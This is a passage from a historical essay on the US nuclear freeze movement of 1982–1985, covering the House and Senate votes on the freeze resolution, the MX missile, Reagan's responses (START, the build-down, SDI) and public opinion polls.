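| March 16 | Siljander | Let the president choose between freezing first and reducing first | Failed, 209–215 |
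| March 16 | Stratton | Protected the modernization and deployment of U.S. weapons | House adopted Zablocki's milder wording, 226–195 |
| April 13 | Levitas | Replaced the freeze with a "build-down," retiring two old warheads for each new one | Failed, 190–229 |
| April 13 | Brown | Made immediate reductions an equal objective | House adopted Leach's version, which named the freeze first, 219–195 |
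| April 20 | Martin | Allowed special attention to the age of each side's weapons | Failed, 204–211 |
| April 21 | Carney | Protected NATO's plan to deploy new missiles in Europe | House limited this to the absence of a bilateral agreement, 221–195 |
| April 21 | Stratton | Excused the president from negotiating anything he certified as unverifiable | House told him to ensure verification instead, 221–171 |
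| April 28 | Siljander | Put reductions and the freeze on the same footing again | House adopted Leach's version, 215–194 |
| May 4 | Levitas | Made the freeze lapse unless reductions followed in a set period | Passed, 221–203 |

The table leaves out the amendments that Zablocki accepted to save time, some of which mattered. In March supporters had blocked a clause by Samuel Stratton, a New York Democrat, that protected the modernization of American weapons. In April they let him add a very similar one, reasoning that it changed nothing because no freeze would take effect until both countries had agreed to it.

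That reasoning was correct, but the clause also let members vote for both the freeze and every new missile in the budget, and cite the resolution's text to show that the votes were consistent.

The final text also allowed each side to replace a weapon with another of the same type, and it left submarines out of the freeze. These additions changed the original proposal less than they seemed to, because Forsberg's plan had made much the same allowances for replacing missiles and submarines.

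On April 21 the House voted 214 to 194 to shorten the debate, which eliminated about 40 pending amendments to a central part of the resolution, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983). The House still needed another two days and a special rule limiting each remaining amendment to 30 minutes to reach a final vote.

### The Levitas amendment

Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, won the most important change on the last day. His amendment required that reductions follow the freeze "within a reasonable, specified period of time." If they did not, the freeze would end.

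Forsberg had meant the freeze to hold for as long as it took to negotiate reductions. Under the Levitas amendment, either government could end it by letting those negotiations fail. In 1982 Levitas had proposed a two-year limit, which would have let a government that wanted to deploy a new missile stall until the freeze expired. A freeze alone would leave both countries with enormous arsenals, and Levitas thought negotiators would work harder on reductions if they stood to lose the freeze.

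Which of them was right depends on how much each government valued the freeze. The deadline would push both governments toward reductions if they wanted to keep the freeze, but it would give a government that wanted to end the freeze an acceptable way to do so. Since Reagan had opposed the freeze from the start, supporters had good reason to worry that he would use the deadline to end it.

They accepted the amendment reluctantly. Stephen Solarz, a New York Democrat, tried to replace it with a clause that asked only for reductions as soon as possible after a freeze. The House sided with Levitas, 221 to 203, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

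Supporters still had reasons to vote for the amended resolution. It set no deadline of its own and left American and Soviet negotiators to decide what period was reasonable. Once the opponents had won this point, they stopped holding up the final vote. Rejecting the resolution now would have left supporters with nothing to show for seven weeks of debate.

The House passed H.J.Res. 13 that evening, May 4, by 278 to 149, as Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) records. At least 75 of the yes votes came from members who had not voted against the Levitas amendment. Some would probably have supported the resolution without it, but the final margin of 129 was far larger than any the sponsors had won in contested votes on amendments.

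Both sides claimed to have won. Robert Michel, the Republican leader, who had compared the resolution to 50 pounds of jello, declared that "the pure 'freeze' has lost." In a statement the next day, Reagan called the Levitas amendment "especially welcome" but refused to support the resolution, which he found ambiguous and inconsistent (Reagan Library, 1983). The resolution was ambiguous, but Reagan's own allies had introduced much of the ambiguity.

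### What the resolution could compel

Members spent hours arguing about whether the resolution was binding. Hyde said that Zablocki was standing on two stools, one marked "binding" and the other "not binding," and that he feared the chairman would get a hernia as the stools drifted apart. The confusion was understandable because H.J.Res. 13 was a joint resolution, which, like a bill, becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

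But the resolution would not have required a freeze even if it had become law. It set out what the START talks "should" aim for and stated that it did not override the president's power to make treaties. A freeze would still have required Reagan to propose one, the Soviet government to agree to the terms, and two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Until then, the resolution expressly allowed the United States to modernize and deploy its weapons, so work on the MX could have continued.

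Reagan was not going to sign the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The resolution had received 278 votes in the House on May 4, seven short of the 285 needed for an override if all the same members had voted again.

A stronger text would have faced a constitutional objection. In September 1982 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee had condemned even the Foreign Relations Committee's mild resolution, which praised Reagan's proposal, as an unconstitutional exercise of congressional power.

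The resolution could still send a signal. Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, called it "basically a message to the president" and urged his colleagues to send it and get on with other business. Administration officials worried that freeze resolutions also showed the Soviet Union what Congress was likely to accept. They argued that this might encourage Soviet leaders to bypass the negotiators and appeal to the American public, while nobody could put similar pressure on the Kremlin. This is a fair argument against such resolutions, but it depends on their having some influence.

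The Soviet Union also offered less than the freeze called for. In May 1982 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to freeze the number of strategic weapons as soon as START began, but would only limit their modernization. A president who adopted the House's proposal would still have had much to negotiate.

Congress could stop a weapon more directly by refusing to fund it, which did not require a treaty. Lowenthal and Freedman estimated that a freeze would affect at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion requested for strategic forces in fiscal 1983.

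### Defeat in the Senate

The resolution's prospects in the Senate were always poor. Republicans had the majority, and in March 1983 a news agency report, *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, put the number of senators in support at 34.

Kennedy finally forced a vote on October 31 by offering the freeze as an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt limit. The existing limit was due to expire at midnight. The Congressional Record (1983) shows the leaders of both parties trying to keep other amendments off the bill that afternoon so that the Senate could finish in time. American troops had invaded Grenada six days earlier, which gave senators another urgent subject.

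Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican, moved to table Kennedy's amendment, a motion that would kill it without a direct vote. The motion passed 58 to 40, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983). A few Democrats must have voted with Dole, since Republicans held fewer than 58 seats.

### The MX vote and what the freeze vote was worth

On May 24, 1983, less than three weeks after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*, 1983). A presidential panel, the Scowcroft Commission, had recommended going ahead with the missile. The Senate agreed the next day, 59 to 39 (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 114*, 1983).

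The vote totals alone show that many members voted for both the freeze and the MX missile. The House has 435 seats, so at most 196 members did not vote for the MX. Even if all of them had voted for the freeze, the other 82 of its 278 votes must have come from members who later voted for the missile. That is nearly a third of the freeze majority, and the true number was probably higher, because some members who opposed the MX may also have opposed the freeze.

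The historian Henry Maar argues in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections while watering down the resolution. The MX vote supports this reading. Dozens of members voted for the missile, one of the main weapons the freeze was meant to stop, three weeks after supporting the freeze, and they could do so without repudiating their earlier position.

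But later votes on the MX were much closer. On July 20 an amendment to remove the money for buying the missile failed by 207 to 220 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 248*, 1983). Another attempt failed by 208 to 217 on November 1 (Southern Changes, *Southerners in Congress Save the MX*, 1984). The administration's margin in the House had fallen from 53 votes to 9 in just over five months. If members who had endorsed the freeze found the missile harder to defend, the resolution may have constrained later budgets even though it had no legal force.

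It is hard to credit the resolution with much of this change, because the MX had other problems. In March 1982 a Senate Armed Services subcommittee voted 9 to 0 against paying to build the missile until the administration found a suitable way to base it, and Lowenthal and Freedman treat that opposition as separate from the freeze. That December a Senate aide told The Christian Science Monitor (*On the MX, Congress follows public*) that members were looking for budget cuts and doubted the latest basing plan.

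The same article contains better evidence that the movement had some effect. The MX missile was to be based in Wyoming, where Republican Senator Alan Simpson belonged to an Episcopal church whose bishop and many members supported the freeze. That pressure reached Simpson about five months before the House passed H.J.Res. 13. The MX votes seem more likely to have been difficult because of constituents like these than because members of Congress felt bound by a resolution that expressly let them buy the missile.

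The pressure did not stop the MX. During the May 1983 debate, Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, warned that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently canceled after reaching that stage of funding. In 1985 the House voted 211 to 208 to remove the money for twelve more missiles, then reversed itself by 214 to 210, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects, OKs 12 MXs*.

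## The Reagan administration's response, 1982–1984

The White House started working against the freeze more than a year before the House passed its resolution. Santese writes that through 1981, officials had worried more about protesters in Europe than about those at home. That changed when Kennedy and Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate in March 1982. By the end of June, officials had organized a campaign against the freeze, Reagan was speaking differently about nuclear war, and American negotiators were in Geneva with a rival proposal. These efforts continued at the same time for much of the next two years and sometimes interfered with one another.

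### The campaign against the freeze

Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser in 1982, told Wittner in a 1999 interview that officials considered the freeze a serious movement that could lose them votes in Congress for new weapons and perhaps the 1984 election. He recalled "a huge effort" to counter it. He chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Defense and State Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the U.S. Information Agency, and told its members and their deputies to travel the country speaking against the freeze.

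White House papers from the time largely support his account. On April 22, 1982, McFarlane's superior, William Clark, proposed a coordinated public relations strategy in a memo quoted in Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace* (2011). James Baker, the chief of staff, then put McFarlane in charge of policy and David Gergen, the communications director, in charge of publicity. By May 28, according to Maar, Gergen was reporting that he and McFarlane chaired a "Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues." Santese gives the group a different name and identifies Clark as its leading figure, so there may have been two overlapping groups. The administration denied at the time that it was running a campaign against the state referendums.

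Some White House officials advised caution. Red Cavaney, who worked in the public liaison office, warned on April 16 that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralize the movement completely. He suggested reducing its intensity and not deriding its supporters, whose beliefs might rest on moral conviction. Clark wanted officials to meet critics such as Roger Molander, a former National Security Council official who was organizing Ground Zero Week, a series of local teach-ins on nuclear war.

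Officials followed only part of this advice. Before Wisconsin's September referendum, they phoned and wrote to the governor, sent senior speakers and placed opinion articles, but the freeze still won three-quarters of the vote. In July Reagan told Californians that a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail." The vote there was much closer, which suggests that determined opposition could reduce support for the freeze, although the administration was only one of the freeze's opponents in the state.

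The White House also tried to separate religious voters from the movement. An anonymous memo that circulated in December 1982 recommended answering the Catholic bishops by stressing abortion, on which they agreed with the president. Cavaney assumed that nearly all evangelicals would side with Reagan on the freeze, but Gallup found that they favored it by about three to one. On March 8, 1983, Reagan made his case to the National Association of Evangelicals in the speech where he called the Soviet Union an evil empire. He said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires."

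All this was ordinary political opposition. It gave the movement nothing and borrowed nothing from it, so it was neither concession nor co-optation.

### The charge of Soviet control

In October 1982 Reagan told veterans' groups that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. On November 11, nine days after the freeze won in eight states, he told reporters there was "plenty of evidence" that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement. He cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. But the committee's chairman, Edward Boland, said that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed, managed or manipulated the movement. The FBI's report, released in declassified form in March 1983, supported Boland.

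In December 1982 Reagan was still linking the freeze to the Soviet Union, saying that Brezhnev had been the first to propose one, in February 1981. But Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed a freeze amendment to SALT II in 1979, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" had appeared ten months before Brezhnev's proposal, and western Massachusetts had already voted on a freeze.

There was some truth behind the charge. The Soviet government hoped protests would persuade Western European countries to refuse the new NATO missiles, and Peterson describes its attempts to exploit the peace movement for that purpose. The organizers of the Central Park rally, which Reagan mentioned in his November remarks, included the Communist-backed head of the U.S. Peace Council. But helping a broad coalition organize one rally is very different from founding or controlling a campaign that grew out of town ballots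 and church meetings.

### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

Reagan's first replies to the freeze were inconsistent. On March 16, 1982, he said it did not go far enough, because he wanted reductions. On March 31 he said it would preserve a Soviet margin of superiority. The second claim alarmed his diplomats, since a president who admits that the United States is behind may frighten its allies. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* describes State Department spokesmen backtracking at once. Richard Burt, who ran the department's politico-military bureau, went on television the next morning to explain that Reagan had meant only that the Soviets had the momentum.

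In a radio address on April 17, the day before Ground Zero Week began, Reagan used new language, at least partly to answer the movement. He said that every president of the nuclear age had come to accept that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you" (Reagan Library, 1982).

The change in Reagan's language did not alter military planning. At a meeting four days later, General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan that the administration's own guidance for nuclear war required 13,000 to 15,000 strategic weapons, when the United States had about 9,000. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that the guidance would not really apply if an agreement restrained the Soviet Union, but nobody at the meeting suggested that the president's statement had already made the guidance obsolete.

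The new language was still a small but real concession. Officials' talk of surviving or winning a nuclear war had driven many people into the movement, and the Catholic bishops were drafting a letter that called for public resistance to such talk. Reagan publicly agreed with his critics on that point. But as a reply to the demand for a freeze, "I'm with you" was co-optation, because he claimed the protesters' cause as his own while rejecting their proposal.

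James Cicconi, a White House aide who assisted Baker, argued that unless the administration adopted "freeze language" it would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement." According to Time, the White House had helped draft the Jackson–Warner resolution, the Senate alternative that postponed a freeze until after reductions. This involvement makes the resolution a clearer case of co-optation than its text alone would suggest.

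Reagan's language softened unevenly after that, as the evil empire speech shows. The larger change came on January 16, 1984, in a speech about relations with Moscow. Reagan imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, meeting an American couple, Jim and Sally, and asked whether they would argue about their governments or compare notes about their children. "Who wrote this shit?" a bewildered staff member asked, according to Maar.

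Maar treats the new tone as a result of antinuclear pressure. The memoirs of George Shultz, who had replaced Haig as secretary of state, provide some support for this. Shultz recalled Reagan saying in the fall of 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue," he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark shows that Reagan had the political pressure in mind, but also that he was considering something much more drastic than a freeze. Peterson traces his interest in abolishing nuclear weapons to 1945, and Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, likewise emphasizes the president's own convictions.

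By January 1984 the Senate had rejected the freeze. The first new American missiles had reached Western Europe, and the Soviet Union had broken off the Geneva talks in response. Reagan had good reasons to reassure his allies and reopen contact with Moscow, and he faced an election in November. These circumstances can explain the speech without the freeze campaign, so it is safer not to count it as a concession to the movement or an attempt to co-opt it.

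### START

The administration had begun work on the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks before the freeze became a national issue. A memo of July 29, 1981, now at the Reagan Library, records that Richard Pipes, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, wanted preliminary discussions with the Soviets and complained that nobody had properly examined the theory behind SALT. Reagan named the new talks in a speech that November.

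The same speech contained the "zero option," an offer to cancel the new NATO missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own medium-range missiles. Here the pressure came from Europe. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes West European leaders pressing for talks in early 1981, and national security adviser Richard Allen and his aides calling that pressure blackmail. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, expected Moscow to refuse it, which would clear the way for the NATO missiles.

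The movement did not cause START, but it may have affected the timing. The best evidence is the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, the declassified record of the April 21, 1982, meeting at which General Jones spoke. Most of the discussion was about what to limit. The options included launchers, warheads and throw-weight, which is the payload a missile can carry. The Soviet Union had a large lead in throw-weight. Reagan wanted to concentrate on land-based missiles because they could arrive with little warning.

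Secretary of State Haig then turned to politics, saying the administration needed "a dramatic proposal to reverse the momentum over the peace movement" and to put Reagan "on the side of the Angels." Weinberger wanted an announcement before the president's trip to Europe in June, so that it would dominate the summit there. Eugene Rostow, the arms control director, considered the antinuclear movement important but was more troubled by signs that Americans wanted to withdraw from Europe. Haig also insisted on preserving the MX "at all cost."

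Peterson concludes that political calculation, more than questions of war and peace, governed the response to the freeze. This fits his evidence, much of which comes from the files of political and public relations aides. The council's minutes are a useful check on his conclusion, because they show that the council spent most of an hour on throw-weight and verification. Strategists shaped the proposal, but they worked faster because of the protests and the European trip.

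Other dates suggest haste. Reagan announced the American position at Eureka College on May 9. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he signed the directive defining the goal of START five days later, and the council met again on May 21 to work on the negotiating position. The talks opened on June 29. In *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*, a briefing for Congress, Wrenn (1982) judged that the European and American movements had helped push the administration from studying the question to negotiating.

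The United States proposed that each side cut its ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000, with no more than 2,500 on land-based missiles. Each side could keep 850 missiles. Other limits, including those on cruise missiles, would come in a second phase.

A freeze would have kept every existing warhead and stopped new ones, whereas START would have removed thousands of existing warheads but let both countries build new ones within the limits. People who had backed the freeze because there were too many nuclear weapons could therefore see START as the more ambitious plan. They did not see the chart General Jones had shown the council in April. It indicated that the total number of American warheads would rise under the proposals then being considered, because new bombers and submarines would add weapons faster than the cuts removed them.

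The plan also required more of the Soviet Union, which kept most of its warheads on land. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested STALL as a better acronym. Some conservatives had the opposite complaint. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that the activist Terry Dolan thought the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

Dolan had a point about the talks. Santese argues that pressure from worried citizens, Congress and NATO governments forced Reagan to present a proposal before he had finished the buildup he wanted to negotiate from. Opening talks early was a concession, and the movement can claim part of the credit for it. But the American position in those talks protected the MX and the other weapons that a freeze would have stopped.

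### The Scowcroft Commission

In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for production of the MX missile, largely because nobody had found a convincing way to base it. On January 3, 1983, Reagan appointed a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general who had been President Ford's national security adviser. The report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) describes its task as examining the future of land-based missiles and recommending how to base them, a task that did not include the freeze.

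The commission proposed a compromise in April. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, which pleased the Pentagon, but also developing a small single-warhead missile and putting more emphasis on arms control. Reagan endorsed the package on April 19, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983) reported.

The small missile addressed one of the dangers that had inspired the freeze, a first strike, because attacking single-warhead missiles uses up more warheads than it destroys. A freeze would have banned the small missile too, which troubled some Democrats who took arms control seriously. Albert Gore had argued for single-warhead missiles before the commission existed, and Les Aspin became one of the commission's main allies in the House. Both had helped shape the freeze resolution.

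The commission also weakened one of Reagan's arguments against the freeze. He had warned in 1982 that a freeze would lock in a "window of vulnerability," in which Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. His commission proposed putting the new missiles in the same kind of silo. It accepted that they would be vulnerable there, but reasoned that the Soviets could not effectively attack American missiles, submarines and bombers at once. Freeze supporters could have made the same sensible argument.

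Reagan created the commission to save the MX missile after its basing plan had failed, a problem he would have faced even without a freeze campaign. The commission was therefore not an attempt to co-opt the freeze or a concession to it. But its report gave members of Congress a respectable way to support both arms control and the MX.

### The build-down

In early 1983, Senators William Cohen, a Maine Republican, and Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, promoted the build-down, which would require a country to retire more than one old warhead, usually two, for each new one it deployed. Under a two-for-one rule, the United States could deploy all 100 MX missiles, which would carry 1,000 warheads, if it retired 2,000 older warheads. A freeze would have stopped the MX entirely.

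On September 9, 1983, Cohen, Nunn and Senator Charles Percy sent Scowcroft a more elaborate version (Reagan Library, 2024). Their "double build-down" would reduce each side's missile warheads from 8,000–9,000 to about 5,000 and roughly halve the total destructive capacity of its missiles and bombers. The number of warheads a country had to retire for each new one would depend on the weapon. It might be three for each new warhead on a large multiple-warhead missile, which would make small missiles more attractive.

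Nunn aimed his press release at supporters of the freeze. He said the plan would have the virtues of a freeze, because it put a ceiling on warheads and destructive power, and would go further by guaranteeing reductions. It would also avoid what he called the freeze's "grave danger," which was that it would ban even those new weapons that made a first strike less likely. This was a good argument for a voter or member of Congress who wanted fewer weapons and had no strong objection to modern ones. Forty-three senators had sponsored the original build-down.

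The administration was much less interested in the build-down itself than in the votes it could win in Congress. Before a council meeting on September 10, Clark sent Reagan a briefing, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*. He wrote that the main question was whether the recommended version went far enough to "protect the modernization program" and head off "unhelpful" arms control proposals from Congress. An attached paper said the START position needed no fundamental changes, but it called for a build-down because members of Congress wanted one in return for supporting new weapons.

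The paper's basic plan departed from a strict build-down by dropping the link between new warheads and old ones. Each side would instead retire about 440 warheads a year until it reached 5,000, which would take a little over eight years. One reason for dropping the link was that inspectors would find it hard to decide when an improved Soviet missile counted as a new one. A fixed schedule also prevented a government that had just modernized its forces from avoiding cuts by building nothing new for a few years.

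The proposed cut was smaller than it looked. The plan started from 8,800 warheads on each side, a figure that assumed every missile carried the largest number it had carried in tests. The United States had actually deployed 7,300, so 1,500 of the warheads it promised to retire did not exist. The paper anticipated this criticism and supplied a reply, which was that counting this way made verification possible and that the real goal was 5,000 deployed warheads, whatever the starting count.

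By the end of September the administration had restored the link to modernization, with the yearly schedule as a minimum. In *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, Jonathan Howe told Shultz that the council's staff wanted to "convey the impression" of putting the build-down into effect immediately, while protecting the main START position by assigning the build-down to a working group. He expected the administration's discussions with six sympathetic congressmen to focus on keeping their support for the MX. Reagan adopted the build-down in October, and on November 1 the MX survived a House vote by a margin of nine.

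The build-down is the best-documented case of co-optation among the rival proposals. Its congressional sponsors seem to have believed in it, and they won some real changes. The administration had already relaxed its limit of 850 missiles and offered to limit bombers and cruise missiles from the start of an agreement. But it made these concessions because it needed the legislators' votes for the MX, and the build-down helped fund a missile that the freeze campaign opposed.

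### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze resolution, Reagan gave a televised speech on defense. Most of it was a familiar case for his military budget. Near the end he asked what would happen if Americans could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles" before they landed, instead of relying on the threat of retaliation. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting research program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars.

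SDI addressed the same fear that had produced the freeze movement. People who had read about the effects of nuclear war and learned that no hospital could treat the survivors now heard the president promise to stop the missiles in flight. Reagan had spent a year telling the public not to trust Soviet agreement or inspectors' ability to detect cheating. A freeze depended on both, but a shield required no trust in Moscow. It also sounded more humane than deterrence because it would protect people rather than threaten to kill others in revenge. But SDI relied on technology that nobody had yet built, and it would not have stopped the production of existing weapons, as a freeze would have.

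Some of Reagan's allies had seen early that missile defense could help him politically against the freeze. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to him that it would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of the freeze. Gregory Fossedal, a Heritage Foundation writer, predicted in Conservative Digest that a satellite-based system would turn the movement "inside out." Santese notes that the speech followed the advice of the 1982 anti-freeze group, which wanted Reagan to show that he shared the public's fear of nuclear war.

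That is good evidence that people around Reagan saw SDI as an answer to the freeze, but it doesn't establish that he launched the program to counter the freeze. Santese's argument rests mainly on the timing and wording of the speech. The announcement surprised Shultz and several other advisers, which would be odd if departments had planned it together as publicity. Reagan refers to advice from the Joint Chiefs in the official text, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan 1983). Trouble over the MX had also given the military a reason to consider defenses against Soviet missiles, and Reagan had long disliked relying on retaliation.

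SDI therefore seems to have had several origins, with the freeze movement influencing when and how Reagan presented it. Whatever his motives, the effect was to co-opt the movement. He adopted its goal of a world free from the nuclear threat and gave the public hope of reaching it without halting any weapons.

Activists replied that Star Wars would extend the arms race into space, wreck arms control, and violate the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty restricted missile defenses because a country facing a shield can respond by building enough missiles to overwhelm it. An imperfect shield is also more useful to an attacker than to a victim, because the attacker's shield only has to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. A defensive system could therefore make both governments more nervous in a crisis.

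The campaign also argued that the United States had never researched and tested a major weapons system without deploying it. This was an overstatement, because President Kennedy had canceled the Skybolt missile after several test flights. The campaign's broader objection was that a military program could not solve a political problem. This was harder to refute, though it was also more difficult to turn into a ballot question.

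The freeze had grown by giving people something specific to stop. Activists could name the MX or the Pershing II and say where the missiles would go, but SDI was only a research project. The campaign's leaders struggled to mobilize people against something so abstract. They added material on SDI to their fact sheets but held no public events about it, and for the rest of 1983 they focused on the freeze itself and the missiles bound for Europe.

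## Public opinion and news coverage, 1981–1985

Reagan's campaign against the freeze and his rival proposals barely reduced public support for it. Five polls from 1983 averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against, almost the same as the average of six polls from 1982, according to Wittner. Over those two years, the president had alleged that foreign agents helped start the movement, called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced SDI.

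Reagan had more success on related questions. In a telephone poll of 1,019 registered voters conducted for Time on December 8 and 9, 1982, 59 percent thought the United States had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself, down from 71 percent in October. The share who thought the defense budget could safely shrink had also fallen, from 66 to 56 percent. But support for producing the MX missile had dropped from 45 percent in September 1981 to 35 percent.

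The same poll, taken a month after the freeze won in eight states, found voters less favorable to the movement than to its proposal. Only 32 percent saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June, and 39 percent agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" its leaders. The six-point drop only slightly exceeds the 4.5-point margin of error that Time gave for comparing its polls. Because more than 70 percent supported the proposal, some people must have favored a freeze while distrusting its campaigners.

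### How the wording changed the answers

Two days after the Central Park rally, The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 percent favored freezing both arsenals at their present levels, but only 30 percent favored a freeze if it would give the Soviet Union an advantage.

In May 1983, Gallup tested other conditions by asking 1,540 adults in person about an "immediate, verifiable freeze" on testing, production and deployment, under an agreement between the two governments. The National Association of Evangelicals commissioned the poll because nobody had good data on evangelicals' views on the freeze. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reported that evangelicals favored it by 60 to 18 percent and everyone else by 75 to 16. Evangelicals made up 17 percent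 of the sample, so overall support was about 72 percent, the same as Wittner's average for the year.

| Proposal | Poll | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides freeze at present levels | New York Times/CBS, 1982 | 72% |
| A freeze that gives the Soviet Union an advantage | New York Times/CBS, 1982 | 30% |
| Both sides agree to an immediate, verifiable freeze | Gallup, May 1983 | about 72% |
| The United States freezes alone | Gallup, May 1983 | 22% |
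| Both sides cut their arsenals by half | Gallup, by March 1982 | over 75% |

Forsberg told activists in 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they made their demand bilateral. Support for a mutual freeze was fifty points higher than for a unilateral one, which suggests she was right.

The last figure in the table, from the Congressional Research Service, suggests that the polls may not show support for Forsberg's plan in particular. About as many people approved of halving both arsenals as of leaving them in place and stopping new weapons, which is a very different policy. Many respondents probably meant that they wanted fewer nuclear weapons, or less danger, and would accept any even-handed way of getting there. If so, they could also have accepted START or the build-down.

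Critics of the freeze thought the conditions mattered more than the headline level of support. The Heritage Foundation argued that for two decades Americans had consistently opposed any agreement that left their country inferior or relied on the Soviets to police themselves. The Gallup results give this argument some support, since about three-quarters of the public doubted that the Soviet Union would ever accept on-site inspection. Jim Bell, a consultant who analyzed the poll, thought people treated the freeze as a hypothetical that would be wonderful if the Soviets agreed to it, but that nobody could realistically expect.

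A person could support a freeze at parity and still reject one that favored the Soviet Union. The campaign had always said that its freeze would be mutual and verifiable, so it shared the public's conditions. The campaign and its opponents disagreed about whether a real freeze would meet them.

This also helps explain how the public could heavily favor the freeze and still approve of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms, by 43 to 34 percent in the same Gallup poll. Someone who would welcome a freeze but does not expect Moscow to accept one has no strong reason to object to a president building more weapons in the meantime.

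Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Public mood*, a Foreign Affairs article published before the 1984 election. They analyzed opinion surveys and reported that Americans now believed they could neither win nor survive a nuclear war, and no longer saw the Soviets in black and white. Most people opposed communism but did not want an assertive policy toward the Soviet Union. Yankelovich and Doble took this as a sign that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms control. They also found the public's views contradictory, so a candidate with almost any arms policy could have found some support in them.

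### How often people thought about nuclear war

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments on how ordinary Americans responded to the threat of nuclear war. She reported that 77 percent supported a mutual freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education. But most people seldom worried about nuclear war.

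Fiske found this puzzling because people rated their own risk of dying in a nuclear war as high. In a Pittsburgh survey, the average respondent put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and in a Chicago survey at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. Together, these answers imply roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear war. She points out that a patient given those odds by a doctor would be very upset.

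People's answers about nuclear war depended partly on the question. When interviewers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people mentioned fear and terror, but the interviewer had just raised the subject. When researchers asked how often people thought about nuclear war, the usual answer was not often. The first question measures how frightening people find nuclear war, and only the second comes close to measuring its salience.

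Writers on the period sometimes confuse considering nuclear war possible with expecting it. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-fourths of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. A September 1981 Gallup poll that Cortright describes makes this figure hard to believe. In it, 70 percent considered nuclear war a real possibility, but only 30 percent thought the chances were "good" or that war was certain.

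Public concern appears to have risen in 1982. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* found the public increasingly preoccupied with peace and arms control. According to Powell (2023), a master's thesis on the media events of 1983, the expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was falling by the following autumn. Expecting a war is different from having it on one's mind, but if Powell is right, fear was easing while support for the freeze stayed level.

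Fiske summarized what people did about nuclear war as "Most people do nothing." They did not write to their representatives, join or give money to a group, or even sign a petition. Fiske and the pollster Patrick Caddell, who called the movement's numbers "awesome" in October 1983, were both right. The 2.3 million signatures that the campaign delivered to the UN missions were an enormous number for a volunteer movement, but they amounted to somewhat more than 1 percent of American adults.

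Activists held much the same opinions as everyone else, only somewhat more strongly. They differed more in how much they thought about nuclear war, which was several minutes a day. They also believed that citizens acting together could help prevent it, a belief psychologists call political efficacy. Many supporters of the freeze thought about nuclear war less and did not share this belief.

### Did the freeze move votes?

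The freeze was a visible issue in the 1982 congressional elections, and its supporters ran advertisements against ten Republican members of Congress, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, broadcast the week before the vote. But the program described the economy as obviously the most talked-about issue. With unemployment above 10 percent, Democrats would have expected to gain seats anyway, so their gains are weak evidence that the freeze won votes.

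The 1984 presidential election is a better test, because Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee, had endorsed the freeze and Reagan opposed it. Reagan won about 59 percent of the vote. If voters resembled the people polled in 1983, and 72 percent of them still favored a freeze, then at least 31 percent of the electorate both favored it and voted for Reagan, which is more than half of his voters.

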